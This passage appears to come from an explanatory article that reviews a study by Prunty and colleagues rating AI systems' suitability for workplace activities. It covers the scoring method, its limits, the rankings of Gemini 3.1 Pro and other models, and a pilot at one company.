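GPT-4o mini scores 2.64, mostly because its planning level is very low. These scores are on a logarithmic scale and do not correspond to any probability of doing the job properly.

The scores also can't show whether a system is good enough. If the activity required causal reasoning at level 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably fail, since it has only 1.44. Its score would still be 4.48, because the survey measures how much a capability matters, not how much of it the task requires. Prunty and colleagues call this the main limitation on the survey side. They would like to rate the demands of work tasks with the same rubrics as the test questions, but no suitable collection of tasks exists for most jobs. The OECD's index relies on judgement, but it does compare a required level with an achieved one.

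An average also lets strengths make up for weaknesses, whereas in the model behind the profiles, the weakest ability largely determines the result. The authors leave the choice between these rules to whoever uses the scores. If we apply the profiling stage's rule to the invented activity, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score drops from 4.48 to 3.15 and GPT-4o mini's from 2.64 to 1.10. The order stays the same, and it was fairly stable in the study too, where Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first for 17 of the 18 activities when the authors varied the rule.

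In the main results it came first for all 18 activities, with scores between about 4.1 and 4.6. Gemini 3 Flash was always second, and the scores of the other four systems overlapped below it. Prunty and colleagues observe that scores vary far more between systems than between activities, because workers want much the same abilities for every activity. This makes the scores more useful for choosing a model than for choosing which tasks to give it, although the researchers had set out to solve the second problem.

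Averaged over the six systems, administration has the highest score (3.47), followed by research (3.31), and the use of physical tools has the lowest (2.43). That order is plausible, but the size of the scores is not. Gemini 3.1 Pro has no physical body, but it scores at least about 4.1 for an activity defined as using tools or machines and moving objects. The list of capabilities leaves out physical skills, so the score covers only the thinking involved. Among customer service, marketing and HR workers, tool use scores 3.76, higher than any other activity in that domain.

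The authors also multiply suitability by importance to find where AI would be most worth trying. Researching, administration and analysing data rank highest. The priority table seems to measure importance only by an activity's average rank among people who chose it, while the importance figures in the main text also count how many people chose it. With the main-text figures, problem solving would rise from eleventh place to second, and listening would fall from fifth to eleventh or lower.

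Prunty and colleagues present the scores as a way to decide what to pilot, much as an aptitude test can shorten a list of job applicants without replacing the probationary period. They tried this with the answers of 35 employees at one anonymous company. Communicating and researching looked like the best opportunities there, while the systems often fell short on problem solving and computer use, which were important activities. Prunty and colleagues do not report any trial in which the company gave those tasks to an AI system and compared the results with the scores.
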